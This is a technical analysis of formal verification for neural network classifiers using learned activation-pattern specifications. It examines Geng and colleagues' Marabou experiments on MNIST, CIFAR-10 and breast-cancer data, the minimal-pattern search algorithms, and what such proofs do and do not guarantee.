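The last row is the main result of the 2023 paper. A ball of radius 1 excludes no images, so the network provably classifies every image that follows the pattern as the digit 1. According to Geng and colleagues, these images include the training image and the test image that lies outside every provable ball around the training image.

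The queries were also manageable in practice. In *Toward Reliable Neural Specifications*, the preprint of the same study, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) obtained this proof on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, under the same ten-minute limit. For this pattern, the 279 free neurons led to far fewer than 10^84 cases.

At δ = 1, the pattern is too coarse to exclude all the counterexamples. However, it helped Marabou find a new one for the digit 9, where the query without a pattern had timed out. This counterexample lies in the ball, so it also answers the query that timed out. The ball without a pattern therefore contains counterexamples for at least four digits.

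With some reservation, Geng and colleagues call the verified pattern a "reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST". Only 959 test images, 9.6% of the test set, follow the pattern, and the paper does not report a proof of pattern robustness for any other digit.

The preprint's abstract claims verification of "the prediction of the entire input space". Marabou's analysis did cover the entire input space, but the guarantee applies only to inputs that follow the pattern. The published abstract replaces that phrase with "a significant region of the input space".

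One illustration in the paper also appears to belong to a different pattern. It shows a test image labelled 7 and, according to the caption, the verified pattern for 1 disagrees with that label. In the coverage counts, however, no image of another digit follows that pattern at δ = 0.99. Eight follow the coarser pattern at δ = 1, for which Marabou refuted pattern robustness. The image probably follows the coarser pattern, in which case it doesn't show a proof exposing a wrong label.

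### Seven images with known counterexamples

The second experiment used all seven MNIST images from the 2021 competition whose balls were known to contain a counterexample, six for the four-layer network and one for the six-layer network. Geng and colleagues first added each image's class pattern at δ = 1 to a ball of radius 0.05. They then used the finer pattern at δ = 0.99 with a ball of radius 0.3.

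The table gives, in order, how many rival digits Marabou ruled out, how many it found a counterexample for, and how many it ran out of time on.

| Predicted digit | Hidden layers | δ = 1, ε = 0.05 | δ = 0.99, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 / 1 / 6 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 / 2 / 4 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 5 |
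| 1 | 4 | 5 / 4 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 / 0 / 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | | 33 / 10 / 20 | 57 / 1 / 5 |

At δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, only one of the seven images passed against all nine rivals. At δ = 0.99, six passed, even at the larger radius of ε = 0.3. Geng and colleagues also state that all seven passed at δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, but they do not list the verdicts. They describe the sixfold increase in radius as an order of magnitude, which overstates it.

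The results for the six-layer network are the best sign that finer patterns make the search easier. All nine queries timed out at δ = 1, and all nine succeeded at δ = 0.99 in the larger ball. But the finer pattern also covers a smaller region, so the successful proofs do not resolve the queries that timed out. An input within 0.05 of the image could still be a counterexample if it follows only the coarser pattern.

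In the one failure at δ = 0.99, Marabou found an input within 0.3 of an image of a 9 that follows the pattern for 9, but for which the network scores 4 at least as high as 9. Pattern robustness requires the network to output 9 for every input that follows this pattern, wherever it lies in the input space. So this input also refutes pattern robustness for the digit 9 on the four-layer network, although 82% of the test images of a 9 follow the pattern.

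The question remained open for 0 and 7. Geng and colleagues write in the preprint that they could prove the property at radii above 0.3 only for the two images of a 1, which the proof for the whole input space already covers. The digit 1 therefore seems to be a favourable case.

### Overlap between the patterns of different digits

For each of the 45 pairs of digits, Geng and colleagues constructed an input that follows both digits' patterns at δ = 1. Since the network cannot predict two digits for the same input, at least one pattern in each pair lacks pattern robustness, so at most one of the ten patterns could have it. The counterexamples in the first two experiments rule out the patterns for 0, 1, 7 and 9.

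At δ = 0.99, no two patterns overlap. Some pairs contain directly contradictory requirements, and Marabou proved that the rest do not overlap. The paper does not give the number of each kind, but contradictions arise easily because any two of these patterns share most of their neurons, and a single contradiction is enough to rule out overlap.

Because the proof rules out overlap between patterns, the earlier coverage counts for δ = 0.99 include no image twice. Exactly 7,839 of the 10,000 test images therefore follow one pattern each, and the other 2,161 follow none.

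Even when no input can follow two classes' patterns, the network can misclassify an input that follows one of them. The counterexample for 9 follows the pattern for 9, so it cannot follow the pattern for 4, yet the network scores 4 at least as high as 9. Someone who used the patterns to check predictions would never get two conflicting answers from them, but could get an answer that disagrees with the network.

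### Results on CIFAR-10

On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, Geng and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per query. They again chose seven inputs from the 2021 competition with known counterexamples. They tested patterns at three thresholds, each with three radii. The table gives the number of inputs for which Marabou completed a proof.

| Radius ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
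|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

These proofs establish less than those for MNIST. Each query compared the correct class with only one other class, the next in numerical order. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, ships are class 8 and trucks are class 9, so the proof for a ship shows only that no input in the region scores higher as a truck than as a ship. The network might still classify some of these inputs as birds or frogs. Proving augmented robustness would require eight more queries per input.

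Four of the 63 queries timed out, but other results in the same experiment settle all of them. For two, a counterexample found for a smaller ball or a finer pattern also lies in the region that Marabou could not finish checking. For the other two, at ε = 0.024 and δ = 0.95, Marabou had proved the same property with the same pattern at ε = 0.12. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the number of properties that hold in that cell is four rather than two.

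As these last two cases show, a smaller region does not guarantee a faster proof. Adding constraints can never make a true property false, but it can send a verifier's search along a slower path.

Finer patterns led to more proofs at every radius, but four of the seven inputs still had counterexamples at ε = 0.12 even at δ = 0.90, and one of them had a counterexample in every setting. Geng and colleagues note that a ball of this size contains "both garbage and good images". A counterexample exposes a fault in the network if it looks like a real photograph, but may only show that the pattern needs more requirements if it looks like noise.

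### The claim of a region 10^3072 times bigger

The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.12, is ten times the smallest. Geng and colleagues describe the larger ball as an input space 10^3072 times bigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so multiplying the radius by ten makes the ball ten times as wide in each of that many dimensions.

This factor compares two balls, but the proofs cover only the part of the larger ball that lies inside the pattern region. In the two-neuron network, the same kind of comparison gave a factor of 4 for the whole larger ball and 2.3 for the covered part. The paper does not estimate the volume of the covered part for CIFAR-10.

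That volume could still be far larger than that of the small ball. If the pattern fixed all 2,568 neurons and each requirement halved what was left of the ball, the pattern would reduce the volume by a factor of 2^2568, or about 10^773, leaving a region about 10^2299 times as large as the small ball. However, a requirement can remove far more than half. If it removes everything, the proof holds only because there are no inputs left to check. The factor of 10^3072 is an upper limit on the gain, and there is no published lower limit.

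The experiment also has no smaller proof to use as a baseline. It used the seven inputs because the competition had found counterexamples in their balls, which means local robustness without a pattern was false for all seven at the competition's radii.

### Whether the proofs cover the reference images

A proof of augmented robustness covers the reference image at the centre of the ball only if that image follows its own class pattern. Otherwise, a proof for MNIST is unlikely to cover any real image, because even two images of the same digit are rarely within 0.3 of each other.

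Geng and colleagues do not report whether the 14 images with known counterexamples follow their activation patterns. Based on the MNIST coverage figures, the chance that all six images for the four-layer network follow their patterns at δ = 0.99 would be roughly 29% if they were random test images of their digits. But all six lie close to a counterexample, so they may well be less typical of their class, which would make the chance lower.

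The uncertainty is greater on CIFAR-10, because the published paper gives neither the coverage of the class patterns nor the number of neurons they fix. The three proofs at ε = 0.12 that support the claim of a tenfold increase all use δ = 0.90, a threshold at which only 7.8% of MNIST test images followed their patterns. Coverage on CIFAR-10 could be higher, because neurons' states may be less consistent across photographs of the same class, which would leave the patterns with fewer requirements. Checking whether the three images follow their patterns would require running the network once on each and comparing the neurons' states with the pattern.

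## Finding the fewest neurons a proof needs

The verified pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 neurons. Each was included because it has the same state on at least 99% of the training images, so the proof may not need all of them. If the proof works without some of these requirements, it is better to drop them, because the coarser pattern's region is at least as large and may contain more unseen images.

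In the 2025 conference version of *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues search for patterns whose requirements are all needed for the proof. They write V(P) = 1 if the verifier proves the required property for pattern P, and V(P) = 0 if it finds a counterexample. A verified pattern is minimal if V is 0 for every strictly coarser pattern.

### Minimal and smallest patterns

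In the two-neuron network, the pattern "a active, b inactive" provably leads to class A, but it is not minimal. We can drop the requirement on a because the margin is at least 0.2 wherever b is inactive. The requirement on b is necessary because the network predicts B at (0.9, 0.8), where a is active. The minimal pattern is therefore "b inactive", whose region covers half of the unit square instead of a quarter.

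A minimal pattern is not always the smallest one. Suppose the network had a third neuron, e = ReLU(x1 − 0.55), with no influence on the margin, and the starting pattern were "a active, b inactive, e inactive". The requirement "b inactive" is still enough for a proof. But "a active, e inactive" is also enough, because its inputs satisfy x2 < x1 ≤ 0.55, which keeps the margin above 0.1. Neither of these two requirements can be dropped, because "a active" alone allows (0.9, 0.8) and "e inactive" alone allows (0.5, 0.9), both of which belong to class B. Both patterns are therefore minimal, but "b inactive" has one requirement and covers 50% of the square, while "a active, e inactive" has two and covers 15%.

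Finding the smallest pattern is much harder than finding a minimal one. The Refine algorithm in the 2024 preprint by Geng and colleagues tests every pattern with one requirement, then every pattern with two, and so on until a proof succeeds. With 102 possible requirements, this could take 2^102 − 1 verifier calls, or about 5 × 10^30. The other algorithms find only a minimal pattern or an approximation to one.

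### Coarsen

The simplest of these algorithms, Coarsen, tries to drop each requirement once:

1. Call the verifier on the full class pattern. If the proof fails, stop without a result.
2. Drop one requirement and call the verifier on the coarser pattern.
3. If the proof succeeds, leave the requirement out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every requirement has had one turn.

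A pattern with n requirements takes n calls after the initial check. The result can depend on the order. In the three-neuron example, Coarsen ends with "b inactive" if it tries neuron a first, and with "a active, e inactive" if it tries neuron b first.

With an exact verifier, Coarsen doesn't need to retry the requirements it kept, even though the pattern has changed since. Suppose it kept requirement r because the verifier found a counterexample x when r was missing. Coarsen only drops requirements after that, so x still meets all the others that remain. The final pattern without r would therefore admit x, and the proof would fail. Any strictly coarser pattern lacks at least one of the final requirements, so it also admits a counterexample, and the final pattern is minimal.

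A real verifier can also run out of time. Geng and colleagues gave Marabou five minutes per query, and Coarsen keeps a requirement when its query times out. The result is still sound, because Coarsen drops a requirement only after a completed proof. However, the final pattern may not be minimal, since a longer run might have shown that some remaining requirements were unnecessary. The argument about x still holds for each requirement kept because of a counterexample, so only those kept because of a timeout are in doubt. Geng and colleagues do not report how many of these there were.

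### StochCoarsen

StochCoarsen saves verifier calls by dropping many requirements at once. In each round it keeps each remaining requirement with probability θ and drops the others. If the verifier proves the resulting pattern, the next round starts from that pattern. If not, StochCoarsen draws a new random selection from the previous pattern.

Suppose the proof needs s particular requirements out of n. A random selection keeps all s of them with probability θ^s. A high θ makes success likely but drops few requirements per round, whereas a low θ drops many but usually fails. Geng and colleagues balance the two with θ = e^(−1/s), for which the chance of success is 1/e, or about 37%. A successful round then takes about 2.7 attempts on average and removes a share of roughly 1/s of the unneeded requirements. By their calculation, the total number of calls is at most about

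e · s · ln n + s + 1,

which grows in proportion to s log n.

This formula assumes that s is known, which it normally isn't, so in practice the algorithm adjusts θ after each call to target the same success rate of 37%. It lowers θ after a success, so that the next round drops more, and raises it after a failure. The method and its analysis come from earlier work by Liang, Tripp and Naik on analysing ordinary programs.

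The bound is useful when a proof needs only a few of many requirements. If it needs ten out of a million, StochCoarsen takes fewer than 400 calls, compared with a million for Coarsen. But for the digit 0 below, where s = 480 and n = 751, the bound is about 9,100 calls, twelve times as many as Coarsen makes.

StochCoarsen also stops when the pattern reaches a chosen size, without checking whether each remaining requirement can be dropped. Any pattern it returns has a proof, but the pattern may not be minimal.

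### OptAdvPrune

Before calling the verifier, OptAdvPrune estimates which requirements the proof needs. It attacks training images to produce misclassified inputs, keeps every requirement of the class pattern that at least one of these inputs violates, and drops the rest. The verifier then attempts a proof with the remaining requirements. If the proof fails, further attacks can produce more misclassified inputs and so restore more requirements.

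OptAdvPrune is based on the fact that a verified pattern must exclude every misclassified input. If such an input violates only one requirement, that requirement has to stay. In the two-neuron network, (0.9, 0.8) belongs to class B and violates only "b inactive", so every proof for class A needs this requirement. The point (0.7, 0.9) also belongs to B, but it violates both "a active" and "b inactive". Excluding it requires keeping at least one of the two, but OptAdvPrune would keep both.

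Geng and colleagues call a neuron essential if it appears in some minimal pattern. They describe the output of OptAdvPrune as an upper bound on the set of essential neurons, but with finitely many attacks it may miss some. On a breast-cancer network, OptAdvPrune selected 61 neurons, which included only 25 of the 31 in the pattern that Coarsen found for the same class. If Coarsen's pattern is minimal, all 31 are essential and OptAdvPrune missed six of them.

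But both patterns passed verification. The pattern with 61 requirements must contain a minimal pattern, which cannot be Coarsen's because the 61 requirements omit six of Coarsen's neurons. This class therefore has at least two minimal patterns, unless timeouts left unnecessary requirements in Coarsen's pattern.

### Results on breast-cancer data and MNIST

The breast-cancer network has four layers of 32 neurons and sorts tumour samples from the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset into two classes. Geng and colleagues extracted its class patterns with δ = 0.95. For MNIST, they used δ = 0.99 and the network from the earlier proofs, which has four layers of 256 neurons. The table shows one class from each dataset. The last column gives the estimated volume of each pattern's region as a multiple of the class pattern's.

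| Class | Method | Requirements | Verifier calls | Test coverage | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Class pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.40% | 1 |
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.35% | 10^5 |
| Breast cancer, label 0 | StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.34% | 10^3 |
| Breast cancer, label 0 | OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.37% | 10^2 |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Class pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.51% | 1 |
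| MNIST, digit 0 | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% | 10^8 |
| MNIST, digit 0 | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% | 10^5 |
| MNIST, digit 0 | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% | 10^2 |

On the breast-cancer data, Coarsen removed about 70% of the requirements for label 0. For label 1, it reduced the requirements from 93 to 32 and raised test coverage from 80.28% to 94.37%. The coverage percentages are consistent with a test set of 43 label 0 cases and 71 label 1 cases, which would mean coverage grew by six cases for label 0 and ten for label 1.

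Coverage cannot rise much further. If a member of a class follows a provably robust pattern for that class, the network must classify it correctly, so coverage cannot exceed the share of the class that the network classifies correctly. The preprint gives a test accuracy of 95.61%, or 109 of the 114 cases, and Coarsen's two patterns already cover 108.

The MNIST results for the digits 1 and 4 are similar to those for 0. Coarsen reduced the number of requirements from 745 to 491 for 1 and from 712 to 506 for 4, and the resulting patterns covered 98.59% and 97.45% of the test images. StochCoarsen needed only 27 and 25 calls. Its patterns had 559 and 562 requirements and covered just under 94% of the test images.

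For the other seven digits, most numbers in the paper's appendix are identical to those for 0, 1 or 4, including the number of verifier calls. For example, the rows for 2 and 7 repeat Coarsen's entire result for 0. This looks like a copying error, so the MNIST evidence rests mainly on three digits.

StochCoarsen dropped 219 requirements for the digit 0 in surprisingly few calls, only 33. That is an average of almost seven per successful call, or more if some calls failed. If the proof needed exactly the 480 requirements that Coarsen kept, a random choice of seven out of 751 would include none of them less than once in a thousand attempts. So other patterns must also be sufficient, unless StochCoarsen's choices were not purely random. Some of these patterns may lie within the 480, if Coarsen kept many requirements only because of timeouts.

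StochCoarsen clearly makes better use of verifier calls than Coarsen on MNIST. It leaves 11% more requirements for the digit 0 and its coverage is almost six percentage points lower, but it makes only 4% as many calls. If each of Coarsen's 751 calls took five minutes, the full run would take more than two and a half days. Each call may involve up to nine queries.

### Baseline coverage in 2023 and 2025

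For the digit 0, the starting coverage is 71.51%, lower than the 79.1% in the 2023 paper by Geng and colleagues, where 775 of the 980 test images of a 0 follow the class pattern at the same threshold. The starting coverage is also lower for the other two digits.

| Digit | Coverage of the class pattern, 2023 | Coverage of the class pattern, 2025 | Coverage after Coarsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 71.51% | 98.78% |
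| 1 | 84.5% | 70.11% | 98.59% |
| 4 | 78.0% | 75.24% | 97.45% |

The 2025 paper does not explain the difference. The older counts may come from a second, six-layer network included in the 2023 experiments. The test images may also differ, since none of the three 2025 baseline percentages corresponds to a whole number of images in the standard test set, whereas all three Coarsen percentages do. With the 2023 figures as the baseline, the gain for the digit 1 shrinks from 28 percentage points to 14, but coarsening still brings coverage close to its limit for all three digits.

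### Whether the MNIST proofs include a ball

A coverage of 98.78% means that almost every test image of a 0 follows the coarsened pattern. A proof covers almost every such image only if it applies to the whole pattern region. If Marabou checked only the part of the region inside a ball around some reference image, the proof guarantees nothing about test images outside the ball, even if they follow the pattern.

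In the 2025 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues define only pattern robustness, which does not restrict inputs to a ball. In the preprint, they report the same MNIST results but accept a pattern that has either pattern robustness or augmented robustness, and they do not state which of the two Marabou checked.

Earlier results give some reason to suspect that the 2025 proofs were restricted to a ball. In the 2022 preprint of their first study, Geng and colleagues could verify beyond a radius of 0.3 only for images of a 1, with ten minutes per query. In 2025, Marabou verified the class pattern for 0 within a five-minute limit. Coarsen then freed another 271 neurons, bringing the total to 544 of 1,024, and Marabou still completed the proof in time. Without a ball, this would be a large improvement, though the 2025 experiments ran on a server with 172 gigabytes of memory rather than a laptop.

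The digit 9 raises a similar doubt. In 2023, Marabou found a counterexample to pattern robustness for this digit on the same network and at the same threshold, so Coarsen should have stopped at its initial check. However, the 2025 appendix lists a coarsened pattern for 9. That row repeats the figures for 4, so it may be a mistake.

The safest reading is that Coarsen found much coarser patterns that still passed whatever test Marabou applied. The claim that these proofs cover about 98% of unseen images depends on the experiments having used the definition in the 2025 version.

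### Estimating the volume of a region

Coverage counts only images in a dataset. To compare whole regions, Geng and colleagues estimate their volumes, because computing them exactly is at least NP-hard. They approximate each region by a box:

1. Among the training examples that follow the pattern, choose the one whose largest distance to any of the others is smallest. This is the anchor.
2. From the anchor, change one input coordinate at a time, upwards and downwards, and find by binary search how far it can go before the input stops following the pattern.
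3. Multiply the resulting widths to get the volume of the box.

The two-neuron network shows how much the answer depends on the anchor. The region where b is inactive is exactly twice as large as the region where a is active and b is inactive.

| Anchor | Box for "a active, b inactive" | Box for "b inactive" | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.45) | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 | 5.5 times |
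| (0.5, 0.25) | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 | 1.5 times |

The anchor (0.5, 0.45) lies close to the diagonal where a switches state, so the box for the finer pattern is far too narrow. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor in a corner of the region heavily biases the estimate, which can distort comparisons between patterns.

Testing one coordinate at a time also doesn't measure the effect of changing several at once. Suppose a region contains the images whose absolute pixel changes from the anchor, summed over all 784 pixels, total at most 0.5. Each pixel can change by 0.5 on its own, so if the anchor is uniformly mid-grey, the estimated box contains every possible image. Its volume is 784!, or about 10^1930, times that of the region. Real pattern regions need not be this extreme, but the possible error is far larger than any of the reported gains. Binary search can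 also miss gaps, because a line may leave a pattern region and re-enter it.

Even taken at face value, the gains are less dramatic than they look. The largest is a factor of 10^9, for the digit 4. Spread evenly over 784 dimensions, it amounts to

10^(9/784) ≈ 1.027,

so the box is only about 2.7% wider in each dimension. A factor of 10^5 means more on the breast-cancer data, which has 30 measurements per case. There, the box is about 47% wider in each dimension if the network uses all of them.

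In ACAS Xu, the regions can be viewed directly. Geng and colleagues compare two patterns for the advice "weak left" in a head-on encounter where the previous advice was "clear of conflict". The finer pattern covers 21.37% of the area where the network advises "weak left", and the coarser one covers 54.43%. These percentages avoid the problems of the box estimate and illustrate how a coarser pattern can fill an irregular region better. However, they describe a two-dimensional slice of the network's five-dimensional input space for one encounter, not an average over many.

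### Patterns in VGG-19

OptAdvPrune can produce a guess without calling a verifier, so it also runs on networks too large to verify. Geng and colleagues applied it to VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They considered only the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers and left the convolutional layers for later work. The experiment covered the five largest classes, with about 1,000 training and 350 test images each.

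| Class | Requirements in the class pattern | Test coverage | Requirements after OptAdvPrune | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978 | 39.42% | 1,863 | 39.42% |
| Labrador retriever | 691 | 39.61% | 661 | 41.28% |
| Acorn squash | 1,003 | 29.23% | 823 | 25.68% |
| Confectionery | 878 | 33.84% | 845 | 23.07% |
| Stone wall | 971 | 31.54% | 865 | 39.61% |

The patterns leave most neurons free but still cover fewer than half of the test images. OptAdvPrune removed only 4% to 18% of the requirements, far less than Coarsen did on the smaller networks. The reported coverage also falls after pruning for acorn squash and confectionery. OptAdvPrune only drops requirements, which cannot reduce coverage, so two of the coverage figures must be wrong if they refer to the same test images.

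The preprint also describes Gradient_Search, which uses the network's local gradients to estimate which neurons matter. It left 256 to 611 requirements and raised test coverage to between 44% and 87%. No verifier checked these patterns either, so the higher coverage may include inputs the network misclassifies.

Geng and colleagues offer two kinds of indirect evidence that the patterns are meaningful. One uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. When they used only the neurons in the pattern for the image's own class in the calculation, the highlighted areas stayed nearly the same. When they used the pattern for a different class, Grad-CAM highlighted other areas. This suggests that the neurons in a pattern carry much of the information behind the prediction, but it does not test whether the network could misclassify an input that follows the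 pattern.

The other test comes closer to that question. It used images that the network classified correctly and that followed their class pattern. On average, about 40% of a class's training images followed the pattern. For each selected image, two standard attack methods produced 100 misclassified versions. None of these followed the class pattern, either before or after OptAdvPrune, but the attacks did not try to preserve it.

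### Provable circuits

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verifiers to explain a network's behaviour by finding circuits, which are small sets of components that reproduce that behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix the outputs of all other components at constants such as zero and compare the result with the full network's output.

Researchers usually compare a circuit's output with the full network's on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a ball around each given example. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the outputs. They can also let the outputs of components outside the circuit range over all the values they take on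 a region of inputs, so that the result does not depend on fixing those outputs at an arbitrary value such as zero.

Their basic search works like Coarsen. It starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time as long as the proof succeeds. A single pass may not be enough for circuits, because adding a component changes what the circuit computes and can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Adding a requirement to a pattern, by contrast, can only remove inputs.

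Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines its components by exclusive-or, an operation that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The full network outputs x2. One component also outputs x2, and two others each output x1. A circuit of these three is faithful because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any one of the three makes the circuit unfaithful, but removing both copies of x1 leaves a smaller circuit that is still faithful.

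They therefore distinguish four degrees of minimality:

| Degree | What the circuit guarantees |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component cannot be removed |
| Locally minimal | No single component can be removed |
| Subset-minimal | No set of components can be removed |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components |

Stronger guarantees take more verifier calls. For n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in on the order of log n calls, while repeated passes need at most on the order of n² calls to find a locally minimal one. Geng and colleagues call an activation pattern minimal if it is subset-minimal, and Coarsen finds such a pattern in n calls because dropping requirements can never remove a counterexample. Hadad and colleagues identify a similar condition, circuit monotonicity, under which their searches give stronger guarantees.

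Their proofs show that a circuit imitates the network, but the network itself may still be wrong. The input guarantee also applies only inside the chosen balls. A small provable circuit therefore does not extend a guarantee to unseen images the way a coarser pattern can.

### Verified explanations

The same kind of search can find a verified explanation when it is applied to input features instead of neurons. A verified explanation is a set of features, such as pixels, that guarantees the prediction when their values are fixed, even if every other feature varies by up to ε. The usual algorithm frees one feature at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can change. Freeing a feature enlarges the region, just as dropping a requirement from a pattern does, so one pass again gives a minimal result if the verifier is exact.

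*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) identifies the timeouts that Coarsen leaves hidden. It sorts features into three groups: invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary without changing the prediction; counterfactuals, for which it has found an input that changes the prediction; and unknowns, for which it ran out of time.

They demonstrate the difference on a small breast-cancer classifier with nine inputs and ε = 0.6. The usual algorithm proves that features 1 to 5 can vary, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on feature 7. It then holds feature 7 fixed, proves that feature 8 can vary and runs out of time again on feature 9. The resulting explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but features 7 and 9 are included only because of timeouts.

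De Palma and colleagues instead record feature 7 as unknown and let it vary in later queries. In the larger region, the verifier finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation now has four features instead of three, but it separates the three with known counterexamples from feature 7, which remains unknown.

This distinction matters more on larger networks. For one MNIST image and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual explanation at ε = 0.25 covered a large part of the image, which made it nearly useless. The pixels with known counterexamples covered only a small part and showed a plausible change into another digit. The FaVeX algorithm also saves time by testing features in batches and reusing parts of earlier branch-and-bound searches.

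Coarsen could label its results in the same way without extra computation, since the verifier already returns either a counterexample or a timeout for every requirement Coarsen keeps. For the MNIST pattern with 480 requirements, these labels would show how many are known to be necessary for the proof.

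## What a verified pattern guarantees and what it does not

Geng and colleagues suggest that a verified pattern could do more than extend a proof to unseen images. If it covers all the data in a class, they write, "it can be considered a machine-checkable definition of that class". A definition of the digit 1 would have to meet two conditions:

1. Every image that follows the pattern is a 1.
2. Every image of a 1 follows the pattern.

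A proof of pattern robustness shows that the network predicts 1 for every image that follows the pattern, but it does not establish either condition. The first condition holds only if all those predictions are correct. The second depends on coverage, which is 84% for the verified pattern for 1. Some of the objections below come from published papers, which appear by name. The others, along with their examples and calculations, are original analysis.

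### Prediction and truth

In the same paper, Geng and colleagues write that data covered by a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class". Their 2023 paper more accurately describes such a pattern as a certificate for the network's prediction.

Suppose we swap the labels of all 1s and 7s in MNIST before training, along with the initial weights of the two class scores. Training treats the ten labels as interchangeable, so every step runs as before with these two scores exchanged, and the hidden layers end up with the same weights as in the original network. Pictures of 1s, now labelled 7, put the hidden neurons in the same states as before, so the counting algorithm finds the same 745 requirements and assigns them to 7.

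The verifier then checks the margins of 7 over the other digits. These equal the margins of 1 in the original network, so the proof succeeds again. If the test labels contain the same swap, coverage also stays at 959 of 1,135 images. The proof is valid, but if the pattern were used to define a 7, it would classify pictures of 1s as 7s.

A complete swap is unlikely, but training data can contain subtler errors of the same kind. If nearly all the training photographs of ships show water, both the network and the class pattern may depend on the water.

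A class pattern comes from labelled examples as well as from the network. If the network had learned a class badly, the class's examples might not share a pattern, or the proof might fail. Proofs do not always succeed, since Marabou found a counterexample for the digit 9. But a successful proof can only show that the network agrees with the training labels in some region, and errors in those labels affect both the network and the pattern.

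Checking whether the images that follow a pattern really show its digit requires correctly labelled images that were not used in training or extraction. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 MNIST test images follow a pattern, and only 24 of them (0.3%) have a different digit's label. All 959 images that follow the pattern for 1 are labelled 1. If new images come from the same source, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of those that follow this pattern will have another label. This evidence comes from counting test images, so it would be just as strong without a proof.

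Geng and colleagues also treat some disagreements between patterns and labels as labelling errors. One example is the test image labelled 7 in their illustration of the verified pattern for 1. However, this image probably follows only the coarser pattern at δ = 1. The evidence is in an appendix, which shows images of other digits that follow a pattern for 1. According to the coverage table, such images can occur only at δ = 1.

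Even if the image followed the verified pattern, the proof would show only that the network predicts 1, which anyone can find out by running the network. Geng and colleagues judge the label wrong because of how the image looks to a person. This makes human judgement the standard for both the label and the pattern, so the pattern does not define the digit.

The region also contains images that differ from real digits in ways that do not affect the network's hidden neurons, so no condition on those neurons can exclude them. The first hidden layer of the MNIST network computes 256 weighted sums of 784 pixel values. An image can therefore change in at least 784 − 256 = 528 independent directions without affecting any of these sums, and all later neurons and the prediction then stay the same too. Pixel values must remain between 0 and 1, which limits the size of such changes, and only an experiment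 could show how strange the resulting images look.

### A specification taken from the network

Engineers normally write a specification independently of the program they want to check. But an activation pattern refers to the network's own neurons, so the verifier is partly checking whether the network is consistent with itself. In the extreme case of a pattern close to the output, such as "c active" in the earlier example, the specification restates the prediction.

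This circularity also means that a proof that all inputs following the pattern receive a certain prediction gives the user no new information about a single image. The user has to run the network to check whether the image follows the pattern, and that run already gives the prediction.

Following a verified pattern does not make a prediction stable under small changes to the input. The training image of a 1 from the earlier experiments follows the verified pattern, but it has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, outside the pattern region. A proof about a ball around a received image also covers the unseen clean image nearby, whereas a pattern proof may not.

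The proof establishes, before any input arrives, that every input with these neuron states must receive the same prediction, which testing alone could not establish.

Geng and colleagues defend learned specifications by describing a "chicken-egg problem". People use machine learning for tasks they cannot define formally, but verification needs a formal definition. Geng and colleagues conclude that an algorithm has to learn the specification, and they regard balls around examples as a very overfitted way of learning it.

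This is a good argument for learning a specification, but the specification need not come from the network under test. One could extract the pattern for 1 from a second network, trained on different images, and try to prove that the first network predicts 1 for every input that follows that pattern. The verifier would need to analyse both networks together, as Hadad and colleagues do when they compare a circuit with a full network. This would compare two separate models, although their training data could still share errors.

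### Empty regions

If no input follows a pattern, the verifier can prove any claim about inputs that follow it, including opposite predictions, because the region contains no inputs that could be counterexamples.

The counting algorithm can produce such a pattern because it chooses each requirement separately. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and these three neurons:

p = ReLU(0.3 − x1)

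q = ReLU(0.3 − x2)

r = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose one class has three training examples:

| Example | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | active | active | inactive |
| (0.1, 0.95) | active | inactive | active |
| (0.95, 0.1) | inactive | active | active |

Each neuron is active on two of the three examples, so at δ = 0.6 the class pattern requires all three neurons to be active. For p and q to be active, both inputs must be below 0.3, which keeps their sum below 0.6. But r is active only if the sum is above 1. No input satisfies all three conditions, so for any class we choose, a verifier can prove that every input that follows the pattern belongs to that class. It can also prove that the pattern doesn't overlap with any other.

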